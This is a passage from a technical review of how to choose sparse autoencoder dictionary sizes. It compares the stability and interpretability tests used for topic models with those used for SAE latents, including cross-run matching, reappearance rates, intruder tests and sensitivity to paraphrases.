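Stability peaked at the labelled number of topics in six of the eight collections, but in five of those six it also peaked at a smaller number. Without the labels, an analyst would not have known which number to choose. Greene and colleagues take several peaks to mean that a collection has themes at several levels of detail. In the Guardian articles, for example, the three-topic model merged books, fashion and music into one culture topic.

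Some of the stable solutions described the texts poorly. At K = 2, the models often found one small, distinctive topic and put everything else in the other. At K = 5, agreement on the narrow Wikipedia categories was 0.87, although one topic was a seemingly incoherent mixture of all the remaining pages. The 1999 New York Times articles had the opposite problem at K = 4, the labelled number of topics, where agreement was reduced because only some runs split sport into baseball and basketball.

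### How a wrong number can be stable

Clustering theory explains why small numbers of clusters so often look stable. *Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) reviews an example published by Shai Ben-David and colleagues in 2006, in which the data have three clusters, two of them close together. An algorithm that looks for two clusters will merge the close pair every time, so K = 2 is stable even though it is the wrong number.

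Suppose that three equally large, tight clusters lie at 0, 1 and 5 on a line, and that an algorithm with K = 2 minimizes the average squared distance to the nearest cluster centre. Merging the clusters at 0 and 1 gives an average of 0.17, and merging those at 1 and 5 gives 2.67. Any reasonably large sample leads to the first solution, so K = 2 is stable even though there are three clusters. If the clusters lie at 0, 1 and 2 instead, the two mergers are equally good, the result varies by chance, and K = 2 is unstable. Stability therefore depends on whether one solution is clearly better than the alternatives at a given K. A K that is too large can also be stable, for instance if one cluster is so much bigger than the others that splitting it is always the best use of an extra centre.

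Von Luxburg concludes that analysts should discard very unstable solutions but should not assume that the most stable one is right. The raw instability score is also biased towards small K, because instability tends to rise with K even in data without clusters. A common correction divides the score by its value on structureless data, although in von Luxburg's experience this often makes no difference.

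*Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* (Mourer, 2020) proposes a second condition to catch values of K that are too small. A good clustering should be stable, and none of its clusters should split stably into smaller ones. In the example with clusters at 0, 1 and 5, K = 2 fails because it merges the clusters at 0 and 1, and the merged cluster splits cleanly in two. The closest equivalent for an SAE would be to check whether larger dictionaries split a latent in the same way in every run.

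SAEs can also learn the same wrong latents each time they are trained. In Chanin and colleagues' hedging experiment, the error was lowest when a single latent mixed two correlated concepts, so training favors the mixture in every run. An L0 that is too low has a similar effect. A dictionary that is too small or too sparse could therefore give very repeatable results.

### Matching latents across training runs

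There are two common ways to match the latents of two SAEs. One-to-one matching uses the Hungarian algorithm on the cosine similarities between their directions. Nearest-neighbour matching matches each latent in the first SAE to the most similar one in the second, so several latents can have the same match. Nearest-neighbour matching takes much less compute for large dictionaries.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used one-to-one matching to compare two TopK SAEs for the language model Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same data in the same order, so only their random starting points differed. They matched the encoder and decoder directions separately, and called a latent shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7. Only 42 per cent of latents were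 shared. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on the larger model Llama 3 8B, the share was 30 per cent.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M. On average, about 35 per cent of the latents in one run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the latent it was paired with in another run responded to characters inside longer words. A single run can therefore lack interpretable latents that appear in another. They conclude that an SAE usefully divides up the activation space but does not give a complete list of the network's features.

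Earlier studies had found much higher agreement, including the 94 per cent that Leask and colleagues reported for GPT-2. Those SAEs were smaller and used an L1 penalty, and Paulo and Belrose confirmed that both differences matter. Overlap fell as dictionaries grew, and it was higher with an L1 penalty than with TopK. It also fell when more latents were active at once and rose with longer training.

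The share of latents that return also depends heavily on the matching rule. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, applied two rules to the same SAEs, trained on images of handwritten digits. In one setting, 48 per cent of latents had a decoder match above 0.7 in another run, but only 1.7 per cent passed Paulo and Belrose's stricter test. Percentages from studies with different rules are therefore not comparable.

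Too little training can also make latents look unreliable, even when reconstruction is already good. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, training on 25 million tokens gave reconstruction close to that of the full run, but only 17 per cent of latents passed the strict test. The share was 2 per cent at 5 million tokens and 29 per cent at 50 million. Some matched latents in their examples occupy the same position in both dictionaries, which suggests that the runs shared a starting point, so independent runs might agree even less.

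Greene and colleagues drew a new sample of documents for each run of their topic model, whereas Paulo and Belrose changed only the starting point of training. Paulo and Belrose's test can therefore show that training reaches different solutions on the same data, but not whether a latent depends on the particular texts in the training set.

### Reappearance rates over 96 runs

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how reliably each latent returns. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active per token. They took one run as the anchor and computed a reappearance rate for each of its latents,

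p̂ = X/95,

where X is the number of other runs that contain a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They call a latent stable if its rate is at least 95 per cent and unstable if it is at most 5 per cent.

Running the training many times is useful because a few runs cannot distinguish stable latents from fairly reliable ones. A latent with a 75 per cent chance of returning in any given run has a 56 per cent chance of appearing in both of two other runs, but almost no chance of appearing in 91 out of 95.

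The average rate was about 75 per cent. Roughly 52 per cent of latents were stable, 10 per cent were unstable, and the rest fell in between. One-to-one matching gave almost the same set of matched latents as nearest-neighbour matching. The unstable share fell with longer training, then levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens. SAEs for a randomly initialized GPT-2 had few stable latents, so the result depends on the network having learned something.

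Unstable latents often responded to the surface form of words, such as words starting with "Tor", while stable ones more often responded to phrases, grammatical roles and groups of related words, such as "so as to" and other expressions of purpose. Among latents with reliable automatic explanations, the word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of the explanations for unstable latents and 11 per cent of those for stable ones. GPT-5 could tell the two kinds apart with 88 per cent accuracy using only the explanations.

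Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random groups of stable and unstable latents to find out how much each kind contributes. Unstable latents were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44 per cent, so the researchers switched off four unstable latents for every stable one. By these averages, they removed about 1.6 times as many activations from the unstable group. Removing the unstable latents still harmed both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less. Very strong activations were more common among stable latents, which may explain part of the difference.

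### Unstable latents in a shared region

Gerasimov and colleagues compared the space that the decoder directions of unstable latents span in different runs. The main axes of this space in one run described the unstable latents of another run almost as well as that run's own axes did. Unstable latents from different runs apparently cover the same region of activation space but divide it differently, so they are not simply noise.

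They reproduced the effect with synthetic data that had 100 concepts in 32 dimensions. Eighty concepts had directions spread over the whole space, and the other 20 lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run. For the other 20, the SAEs found the plane but not the individual directions within it, and the latents returned only about a quarter of the time.

In GPT-2, the shared region is much larger than a plane. The unstable latents fill roughly 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, as measured by effective rank, compared with about 620 for an equal number of stable latents. A random 500-dimensional subspace contains 65 per cent of a vector's squared length on average, so considerable overlap between runs is unavoidable. Gerasimov and colleagues present the shared region as one mechanism behind instability and do not claim that it explains every unstable latent.

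If the mechanism is common, a smaller dictionary may not eliminate unstable latents. The ambiguity comes from how the concepts are arranged, and any dictionary that covers the region has to divide it somehow.

### When two latents count as the same

These figures all depend on what counts as a match. A cosine similarity of 0.7 is a loose threshold, since two directions can be about 46 degrees apart and still match. At that angle, projecting one direction onto the other keeps only about half of its squared length. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the threshold, the share of stable latents fell for every type of SAE, but the ranking of the types did not change.

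Similar directions do not guarantee similar activations either. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* proves that similarity in direction and similarity in activation can differ completely, even if both SAEs reconstruct the data perfectly. Two latents with identical directions may never be active on the same input, for example when each covers a different half of the cases, while latents with directions at right angles may always activate together.

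Latents with matching directions are usually active on the same tokens. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) checked this in TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents that they trained on Pythia-70M. The median correlation between activations was 0.90 for matched latents and no higher than 0.03 for the second-best match. So although the threshold of 0.7 is loose, most latents matched with it in these SAEs were paired correctly.

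A yes-or-no rule still misses partial matches. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* replaces it with optimal transport, which distributes the weight of each latent in one dictionary over the latents in another so that the weight moves the smallest total distance. A latent's weight is its share of the total squared activation, and two latents are close if their activation patterns are similar. In one pair of SAEs, two latents both responded to words such as "mom" and "dad". About 99 per cent of the first latent's weight went to the second, but this made up only 55 per cent of the second latent's weight, and the rest came from other latents.

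The same method shows which latents the dictionaries disagree on. Across three small language models and two widths, the weak latents that together had 10 per cent of the weight accounted for 28 to 40 per cent of the disagreement between runs, while the strongest latents, with half of the weight, accounted for only 16 to 29 per cent. This fits the finding that unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction, so a simple count of matches gives a lot of influence to latents that hardly affect it.

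### Stable latents at three dictionary sizes

One could choose the width with the largest share of stable latents or the width with the largest number of them. Gerasimov and colleagues report the shares at three widths for nine combinations of model and layer. The table shows four of these combinations, with counts calculated from the published shares.

| Model and layer | 16,384 latents | 32,768 latents | 65,536 latents |
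|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 44.7% (7,300) | 44.0% (14,400) | 43.2% (28,300) |
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 42.1% (6,900) | 55.8% (18,300) | 63.4% (41,500) |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 51.3% (8,400) | 56.9% (18,600) | 31.6% (20,700) |
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 18 | 68.1% (11,200) | 62.9% (20,600) | 50.9% (33,400) |

The two rules often disagree. The number of stable latents was highest at the largest width in all nine combinations. The share of latents that were stable was highest at the smallest width in five combinations, at the middle width in two and at the largest in two. For Gemma's layer 18, choosing by share gives 16,384 latents, while choosing by number gives 65,536.

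The number and the share of stable latents disagree because the number rises whenever a larger dictionary gains any stable latents, while the share rises only if the added latents are stable more often than the existing ones. In GPT-2, each doubling of the dictionary adds stable latents at almost the same rate as before, so the share stays nearly level while the number almost doubles. The share matters to someone who will use every latent and wants a random one to be reliable, while the number matters more to someone who can measure reappearance rates and discard the unstable latents.

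In Pythia-160M's layer 7, the first doubling adds 16,384 latents and increases the number of stable ones by about 10,200, a net gain of 62 per cent of the latents added. The second adds 32,768 latents but only about 2,100 stable ones, or 6 per cent, while the number of unstable latents rises from about 3,100 to 30,700. This is a good reason to prefer 32,768 latents for this layer with this training method. In GPT-2, the net gain is 43 per cent for the first doubling and 42 per cent for the second, so the table gives no reason to stop at any of the three sizes.

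The share of latents that return can drop sharply even if the network has not run out of concepts. Larger dictionaries may be undertrained. Gerasimov and colleagues normally trained on a billion tokens at every width, but the largest dictionary needs about 2.3 times as many tokens as the smallest under Gao and colleagues' rule. Dead latents can also lower the share, because a direction that training has barely moved from its random start will not return in another run. In one of Lim and colleagues' settings, with 256 active latents, 3.4 per cent of all latents were stable, compared with about 16 per cent of those active often enough to measure.

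The number of latents that return also depends on the training method. Choi and colleagues, who optimize the code for each input instead of using an encoder, counted a latent as stable if its average similarity to its matches in other runs was above 0.7. In a dictionary of 12,288 latents for the image model CLIP, their method produced about 9,000 stable latents and an SAE with an L1 penalty produced about 4,000. As dictionaries grew, the number of stable latents kept rising for their method, but for most SAEs it rose more slowly or levelled off, so a plateau may come from the encoder.

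Small differences in the stable share mean little. For GPT-2's layer 7 with 16,384 latents, Gerasimov and colleagues report a stable share of 44.7 per cent in their comparison of widths and 52.2 per cent in their comparison of SAE types. That 7.5-point gap is five times the difference in stable share between the smallest and largest widths.

A high share can also amount to only a small number of latents. Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on the size of the SAE's weights to TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M. The share of live latents that passed the strict test in other runs rose from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent. But in the setting with 40 active latents, the penalty also cut the number of live latents from 16,384 to about 1,700, so the number of shared latents rose only from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit came from the smaller effective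 dictionary, and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn similar ones, but they did not train one to check.

### Duplicates and crowded regions

Duplicate latents can inflate both the number and the share of stable latents. Suppose a dictionary has 100 latents, 50 of them stable, and a larger one adds an exact copy of each stable latent. The number of stable latents rises from 50 to 100 and the share from 50 to 67 per cent, but the larger dictionary represents nothing new. One-to-one matching keeps the copies out of the count only if the other runs do not have copies too.

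Choi and colleagues found that duplicates raised the score in their own method. On CLIP, matched directions had an average similarity across runs of 0.85 without their penalty on similar latents and 0.78 with it. When they removed the duplicates, the score without the penalty fell, while the score with it stayed high. Merging duplicates before counting stable latents is therefore safer. Duplicates probably have little effect on the table of widths, because it covers only TopK SAEs, and Choi and colleagues found duplicates mainly in other types.

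Latents can also become easier to match as a dictionary places more of them in the same region. Suppose a concept is a circle of directions, and each run spaces its latents evenly around it from a random starting angle. With three latents, the nearest latent in another run can be up to 60 degrees away, and in 76 per cent of runs it is within the 46 degrees that the threshold allows. With four latents, the nearest one is never more than 45 degrees away, so the reappearance rate rises to 100 per cent, even though no direction on the circle is more real than any other.

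This possibility makes one of Lim and colleagues' results hard to interpret at first. They tried to predict from one run which latents would return in others. The best single predictor was crowding, the average similarity between a latent and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable latent, the stable one was more crowded about 82 per cent of the time. The researchers had expected the opposite, because an isolated direction seems easier to identify.

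They ran two tests to check whether crowding merely makes matches easier. In the first, they randomly rotated the other dictionary, which keeps its crowded regions but destroys any real correspondence. No latent then had a match above 0.7, and crowding no longer predicted which latents came closest. In the second, the comparison of activations, matched latents agreed best in the most crowded regions. So in this dictionary, crowded latents do return more often. A plausible reason is that important parts of the activation space attract many latents in every run. But all of these tests used one width for each model, so matching could still get easier as a dictionary grows.

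Predicting which latents are stable could reduce the compute needed for a sweep over widths. The classifier, using crowding and five other statistics, ranked a stable latent above an unstable one 87 per cent of the time. A classifier fitted on Pythia-70M worked almost as well on two larger Pythia models, and somewhat less well on GPT-2. But Lim and colleagues kept about the same ratio of latents to dimensions in every model, so a classifier fitted at one width would need checking at another.

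### Consistency and true recovery

Agreement between runs would be a better guide to width if it showed that the latents were correct. Nobody knows the true concepts in a real network, so Choi and colleagues looked for a connection between agreement and correctness in synthetic data. They created 16 settings with 3,072 to 12,288 concepts, whose frequencies ranged from equal to very uneven. They trained their own method and six types of SAE three times in each setting, then compared the agreement between runs with how well the latents matched the true concepts.

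Consistency and recovery were closely correlated, at 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for activations. Choi and colleagues take this as support for using consistency where the truth is unknown, but add that consistency alone does not establish recovery.

The correlations are weaker evidence for choosing a width than they seem. The number of true concepts changed along with the dictionary size, so the experiment did not test what happens when a dictionary is too small for fixed data. The concepts also occurred independently, which leaves out the correlated concepts that cause hedging, where SAEs are likely to be consistently wrong. And because the settings ranged from very easy to very hard, the correlation may be of little help in choosing between two dictionaries that both do fairly well.

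Low consistency between runs is more informative than high consistency, because runs that agree may share the same mistake. If two runs each learn a latent with a similarity of at least 0.95 to a concept's true direction, those two latents must have a similarity of at least 0.80 to each other. So if a latent's best match in another run is below 0.80, at least one of the two runs has failed to recover the direction that closely.

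Stability can also conflict with other checks. In Gerasimov and colleagues' TopK SAEs for GPT-2, lowering the number of active latents (L0) from 80 to 32 raised the share of stable latents from 50 to 62 per cent but reduced the explained variance from 0.90 to 0.86. An SAE with an L1 penalty had a stable share of 81 per cent but an explained variance of 0.83. An analyst who tuned L0 for stability alone would keep lowering it, and could end up with latents that are repeatable but mix concepts.

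### A dictionary pooled from many runs

Repeated runs can also supply the latents for a better dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the decoder directions from several SAEs. One by one, they added each direction to a pool only if its similarity to every direction already there was below 0.7. They then calculated how often each pooled direction returned, initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 most reliable ones, and trained it briefly on about 2 million tokens.

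The new dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. It did slightly better on automatic explanations and on probing with a single latent, but slightly worse on two tests that remove selected latents to change what a classifier detects. A dictionary built from the least reliable directions did worse than an SAE that started from random directions and trained for just as long. A modest number of runs was enough, because the most reliable directions soon dominated the selection.

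Pooling still requires a choice about dictionary size. Gerasimov and colleagues kept 16,384 latents to match the original SAEs, but an analyst could instead keep every direction that returns in at least a chosen share of runs, such as half. The size would then depend on the data, the cut-off and the width of the SAEs in the pool. In one pool, the least reliable of the 16,384 selected directions had returned in about 30 per cent of runs, so a stricter cut-off would have given a smaller dictionary. After the brief training, some of the selected latents had drifted to directions that returned less often, which suggests that the less repeatable directions also help reconstruction.

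## Judging whether latents make sense

A latent can appear in every training run and still mean nothing to the person using it. Topic modellers had the same worry about topics, and tested them first with human judges and later with word counts. SAE researchers now run similar tests with language models as judges. Most of these tests start from a topic's top words or a latent's activating examples, so they can miss what the topic or latent leaves out. This matters when comparing dictionary sizes, because larger dictionaries tend to have narrower latents.

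### Spotting the word that does not belong

*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced two tests for topic models. In word intrusion, a person sees a topic's five most probable words mixed in random order with a sixth, the intruder, and tries to find it. The intruder is improbable in this topic but probable in another, so it doesn't stand out just by being rare. Most people quickly pick "apple" from "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", but they can only guess with "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire". A topic's score is the share of people who find the intruder, and guessing would give about 17 per cent.

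One topic in the study included the words "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven out of eight people chose "taxis" as the intruder, although it was one of the topic's top words.

Topic intrusion tests whether the topics a model assigns to a document suit it. A person reads the document's title and first few sentences, then sees four topics, each shown as eight words. Three are the document's most probable topics under the model, and one is an improbable topic, the intruder, which the person tries to pick out. The score is the natural log of the ratio of the intruder's proportion in the model to the chosen topic's proportion. If these are 0.001 and 0.1, the score is ln(0.001/0.1), or −4.6. A correct answer scores 0.

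Chang and colleagues fitted three kinds of topic model, with 50, 100 and 150 topics, to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. They used LDA, its predecessor pLSI, which estimates each document's topic mix without a prior, and the correlated topic model (CTM), which allows some topics to occur together more often than others. They held out a fifth of each collection to test fit. Eight paid online workers did each task. The table gives the average log-likelihood per held-out word; values closer to zero mean a better fit.

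| Collection | Topics | LDA | CTM | pLSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 50 | −7.321 | −7.334 | −7.338 |
| *New York Times* | 100 | −7.276 | −7.265 | −7.283 |
| *New York Times* | 150 | −7.248 | −7.247 | −7.238 |
| Wikipedia | 50 | −7.526 | −7.533 | −7.538 |
| Wikipedia | 100 | −7.463 | −7.439 | −7.475 |
| Wikipedia | 150 | −7.427 | −7.387 | −7.436 |

Every model fitted best with 150 topics. On Wikipedia, going from 50 to 150 topics lowered CTM's perplexity by about 14 per cent and LDA's by about 9 per cent. But Chang and colleagues found that, within each kind of model, word-intrusion scores tended to fall as likelihood improved. CTM had the best likelihood in three of the six rows, yet its topics scored worst with people. In topic intrusion, the scores for LDA and pLSI hardly changed with the number of topics, while CTM's fell as its likelihood improved.

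Chang and colleagues show the direction of the relationship between likelihood and human scores more clearly than its strength. They give no correlation coefficient, and each trend line is based on only three topic counts. CTM's low scores may also be partly due to the test, since an intruder from a closely related topic is harder to spot. Still, an analyst who chose K by held-out likelihood would have picked 150 topics every time, and people would not have understood those topics any better.

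### Counting which words occur together

Human tests are slow and expensive, so researchers looked for a score that a computer could calculate. Mimno, Wallach and colleagues (2011), in *Optimizing Semantic Coherence in Topic Models*, proposed counting how often a topic's top words occur in the same documents:

C = Σ ln[(D(vₘ, vₗ) + 1) / D(vₗ)]

The sum covers every pair of top words in which vₗ ranks above vₘ. D(vₗ) is the number of documents that contain vₗ, and D(vₘ, vₗ) is the number that contain both words. Adding 1 avoids taking the logarithm of zero. A higher score is better.

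Suppose a topic's top three words are "goal", which appears in 100 documents, "match", which appears in 80, and "referee", which appears in 40. "Match" and "goal" appear together in 59 documents, "referee" and "goal" in 29, and "referee" and "match" in 31. The score is ln(60/100) + ln(30/100) + ln(32/80), or −2.6. If the third word were "kitchen", appearing with "goal" in 4 documents and with "match" in 3, the score would fall to −6.5.

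Later researchers mostly used normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

NPMI(a, b) = ln[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] / −ln P(a, b)

The probabilities usually come from counting words within a window of about ten words in a large reference collection. NPMI runs from −1 for words that never occur together to 1 for words that occur only together. A pair of rare technical terms can therefore score 1, while two common words that also occur in many other contexts score much lower.

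### Automatic winners that people did not see

Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, checked whether these scores still agreed with human judgments. They reviewed 40 papers that introduced neural topic models and found that none included a systematic human evaluation. Researchers had validated NPMI on older models and then used it to rank newer ones whose topics looked quite different.

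Hoyle and colleagues compared LDA with two neural models, each with 50 topics, on Wikipedia and *New York Times* articles. They had at least 15 people judge each topic in each task, having calculated that the eight used by Chang and colleagues were too few to detect differences reliably. One neural model, D-VAE, scored clearly highest on NPMI, with LDA second. People did somewhat better at word intrusion with D-VAE's topics, but they rated LDA's topics higher on a three-point scale.

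The correlation between a topic's NPMI and its human scores was only 0.17 to 0.48, depending on the task and the texts used for counting. Mimno and colleagues' measure also correlated poorly. To see how often an automatic score would mislead someone choosing between models, Hoyle and colleagues repeatedly drew two random sets of 50 topics and treated each set as one model's output. Of the significant differences in NPMI between the sets, 31 to 48 per cent did not appear in the human scores. Even the best automatic measure was wrong about a fifth of the time.

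This was partly because the automatic scores favoured esoteric topics. People said they knew the words in over 90 per cent of cases for LDA, but in only 70 per cent for D-VAE. A D-VAE topic of abbreviations from company earnings reports had an NPMI of 0.56 but a rating of only 1.6 out of 3. An LDA topic about city and state government had an NPMI of only 0.09, yet everyone found its intruder.

Human tests can also underrate topics. One LDA topic combined "bedroom", "bath", "taxes", "broker" and "weeks", and only 23 per cent of people found its intruder. The words come from property listings, so the topic makes sense to anyone who knows the newspaper. Hoyle and colleagues conclude that the choice of judge should depend on who will use the topics and for what.

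### Explanations that predict activations

To judge a latent, researchers usually have a language model read texts that activate it and write a short explanation, for example "words related to peace and calmness". A language model then uses the explanation to predict the latent's behaviour on other texts, and the explanation's score depends on how good the predictions are.

The predictions take three common forms. In simulation, the judge estimates how strongly the latent activates on each token, and the score is the correlation with the real activations. Simulation takes a lot of computing and a capable judge. In detection, the judge only decides which texts activate the latent. In fuzzing, some words in each text are highlighted, and the judge decides whether those are the words that activate the latent.

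Accuracy on a detection test is hard to interpret unless half the texts activate the latent and half do not. Gerasimov and colleagues describe a test with 14 texts per latent, 12 of them chosen because they activate it. A judge who said yes to every text would be right about 86 per cent of the time without reading the explanation. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is more robust because guessing gives 0.5 whatever the mix of texts. It is the probability that the judge ranks a random activating text above a random non-activating one.

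A low score can also come from a poor explanation of a clear latent. Comparisons across widths need the same explaining model, prompt and judge, since a change in any of these could look like an effect of width.

### Intruder tests for latents

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, test a latent without using an explanation of it. They show a judge five short texts, four of which activate the latent, and ask which one does not. That text activates other latents, and random words in it are highlighted so that the formatting does not give it away. Guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time.

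They also test a latent's weaker examples, not only its strongest. They divide its activations by strength into ten groups, called deciles, and draw all four activating texts from the same decile. A latent's score is the average over deciles.

Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 latents from four SAEs for a small language model, SmolLM2. They found the intruder 65 per cent of the time on average, and 78 per cent of the time for the strongest activations. A third of the latents scored above 80 per cent, and one in seven scored below 30 per cent. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the latents in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.85. That is about as high as the correlation between two human judges, which was 0.87 on a smaller set of latents.

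This is good support for using language models as judges, though it comes from a few dozen latents and from people who research SAEs. The choice of judge also matters. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, found only 27 per cent of the intruders, and its scores agreed less well with the human ones. Most of the language models' errors made latents look less interpretable than people found them.

In a variation, all five texts activated the latent, but one came from a different decile of activation strength. When four texts came from the strongest decile and one from the weakest, a language model found the odd one 51 per cent of the time. If latents only marked a concept as present or absent, the model would have had to guess and would have been right about 20 per cent of the time. What a latent responds to can therefore change with how strongly it activates, and a label based only on the strongest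 examples may not fit the weaker ones.

### Why wide dictionaries score well

Explanation scores give little help in choosing a width. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the language model Pythia-160M with about 12,000 to 98,000 latents, or 16 to 128 times the size of the activation vector. Explanation scores stayed roughly level over this range. They also tried a dictionary on the larger Pythia-1B that was only twice the size of the activation vector, with four active latents. Its reconstructions were much worse than those of a dictionary 32 times as large, but its explanation scores were similar.

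*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) cites the benchmark SAEBench as evidence that interpretability improves with width. The two accounts may differ because they are based on different models and scoring methods. Small differences can also be due to chance. Heap and colleagues scored 100 latents per SAE. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, their average has a standard error of 0.02, so a gap of less than about 0.06 between two widths could be noise.

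Even a real improvement would be ambiguous, because these tests are easier for narrow latents. Suppose 100 texts in a collection of 10,000 are about football, and a latent activates on only 40 of them. Its strongest examples are all about football, so a language model labels it "football". In a detection test, the judge correctly applies that label to the activating texts and not to texts about cooking or law, on which the latent is inactive.

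The latent misses 60 per cent of football texts, but only 0.6 per cent of the texts it doesn't fire on are about football. If a test draws ten of those texts at random, there is a 94 per cent chance that none is about football, so the latent can get a perfect score despite its misses. An intruder test has the same weakness, because an intruder drawn at random from those texts will almost always be about something else.

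A wider dictionary can make such gaps more common, for instance through absorption, while also making each latent's examples more uniform and easier to label. The explanation score may then rise even as the latents become less reliable detectors.

### Sensitivity in Gemma Scope

Tian and colleagues looked directly for texts that should activate a latent but don't. They collected 15 texts that activate the latent and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten new ones with the same apparent meaning. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new texts that activate it. They didn't write an explanation of the latent, because in early trials explanations were often too general and led to new texts that didn't activate it.

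The first test covered 2,061 latents from a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million. Sensitivity and explanation scores had a correlation of only 0.24. Among the 1,347 latents whose explanations scored at least 0.9, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 of those on at most a fifth. A latent can therefore have clear examples and an accurate explanation and still miss most texts of the same kind.

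The language model might have written texts that did not match the latents' examples, so Tian and colleagues ran a blind check on latents with high explanation scores. People compared new texts that had failed to activate a latent with that latent's real examples. They rated 79 per cent of these texts indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83 per cent of real activating texts mixed in as a control. Most of the failures therefore occurred because latents did not activate on matching texts.

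They then compared 29 Gemma Scope SAEs for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries with about 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with about a million, so the share of missed texts roughly doubled. The decline remained after they adjusted for how often latents activate. It also appeared in seven other types of SAE with up to 65,000 latents, including Matryoshka SAEs, whose nested dictionaries are meant to reduce the problems of large width.

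These averages leave out many latents. Tian and colleagues needed 15 examples per latent from 2 million tokens, so a latent had to activate on average at least once in about 130,000 tokens. They also dropped latents that failed to activate on shortened versions of their own examples. Together these rules excluded 51 per cent of latents at the smaller width and 79 per cent at the larger. Covering rare concepts is a main reason for building a dictionary with a million latents, but the sensitivity of the latents for those concepts is still unknown.

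The test can also miss a label that is broader than the latent's examples. If all of the examples contain the word "goalkeeper", the new texts will probably contain it too, and the latent will score well even if someone has labelled it "football". High sensitivity means only that a latent responds reliably to texts like its examples.

### Losses among rarer latents

Huang, Jiang and colleagues argue in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (September 2026) that increasing the number of active latents can do more harm than increasing the dictionary size. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and measured sensitivity, which is how often a latent that was active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase of it. As the dictionary grew from 3,072 to 12,288 latents and the number of active latents from 32 to 128, sensitivity fell from 0.650 to 0.585 for rare latents and from 0.998 to 0.956 for common ones.

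Huang and colleagues call latents rare if they are active on 0.5 to 5 per cent of inputs, and common if they are active on at least half. With 128 of 12,288 latents allowed per input, the average latent is active on at most about 1 per cent of inputs, so the rare group includes ordinary latents. They left out latents rarer than this because there were too few cases to measure. The loss was 4.2 points among common latents, not much smaller than the 6.5 points among rare ones.

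To separate the two causes, they trained SAEs with every combination of three widths and three numbers of active latents. The table shows average sensitivity for rare latents.

| Setting | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active latents: 32, 64, 128 | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Dictionary size: 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

Raising the number of active latents lowered the score by 14.8 points, while the average scores for the three widths differed by only 1.9 points. In the widest dictionary, the same increase reduced the squared error from 1.35 to 0.89, so an analyst tuning for reconstruction would have chosen the setting with the least reliable rare latents.

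The TopK cut-off causes this, because a latent just above it can drop out when a paraphrase shifts the scores slightly. In one case, a latent ranked 128th on the original text, the last place within the cut-off, and 155th on a paraphrase with the same meaning. Latents closest to the cut-off dropped out 94 per cent of the time, and those furthest from it 0.6 per cent. With more active latents, the scores around the cut-off were closer together.

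This seems to contradict Tian and colleagues, who found that SAEs with more active latents had slightly higher sensitivity. The two tests sample different activations. Tian and colleagues took ten of each latent's 15 examples from its strongest activations and favored strong ones for the rest, whereas Huang and colleagues counted every activation, however weak. Allowing more active latents adds many weak activations, which would lower the second measure much more than the first. Huang and colleagues also averaged the activation vectors over each text before measuring sensitivity, although their SAEs were trained on single tokens.

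Greater width may still reduce sensitivity somewhat on its own. On the larger model Gemma-2-9B, Huang and colleagues kept 64 latents active and increased the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 latents. Rare-latent sensitivity fell slightly, from 0.672 to 0.647, and there was also a drop in Gemma Scope.

Huang and colleagues recovered some of the lost sensitivity by adding a training penalty that uses pairs of texts and paraphrases. If a latent is active on the original text, the penalty pushes its score on the paraphrase above the scores of the latents just below the cut-off. On GPT-2 texts not used to design the method, sensitivity for rare latents rose from 0.467 to 0.555, which recovers about a sixth of the missed cases. Reconstruction was almost unchanged.

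The repair worked less well on two other models, gaining 1.7 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B and losing 0.8 points on Gemma-2-9B. Huang and colleagues leave open whether the recovered activations make latents more useful to people. Some latents respond to a particular wording and should not activate when a paraphrase changes it.

### Clear latents from untrained networks

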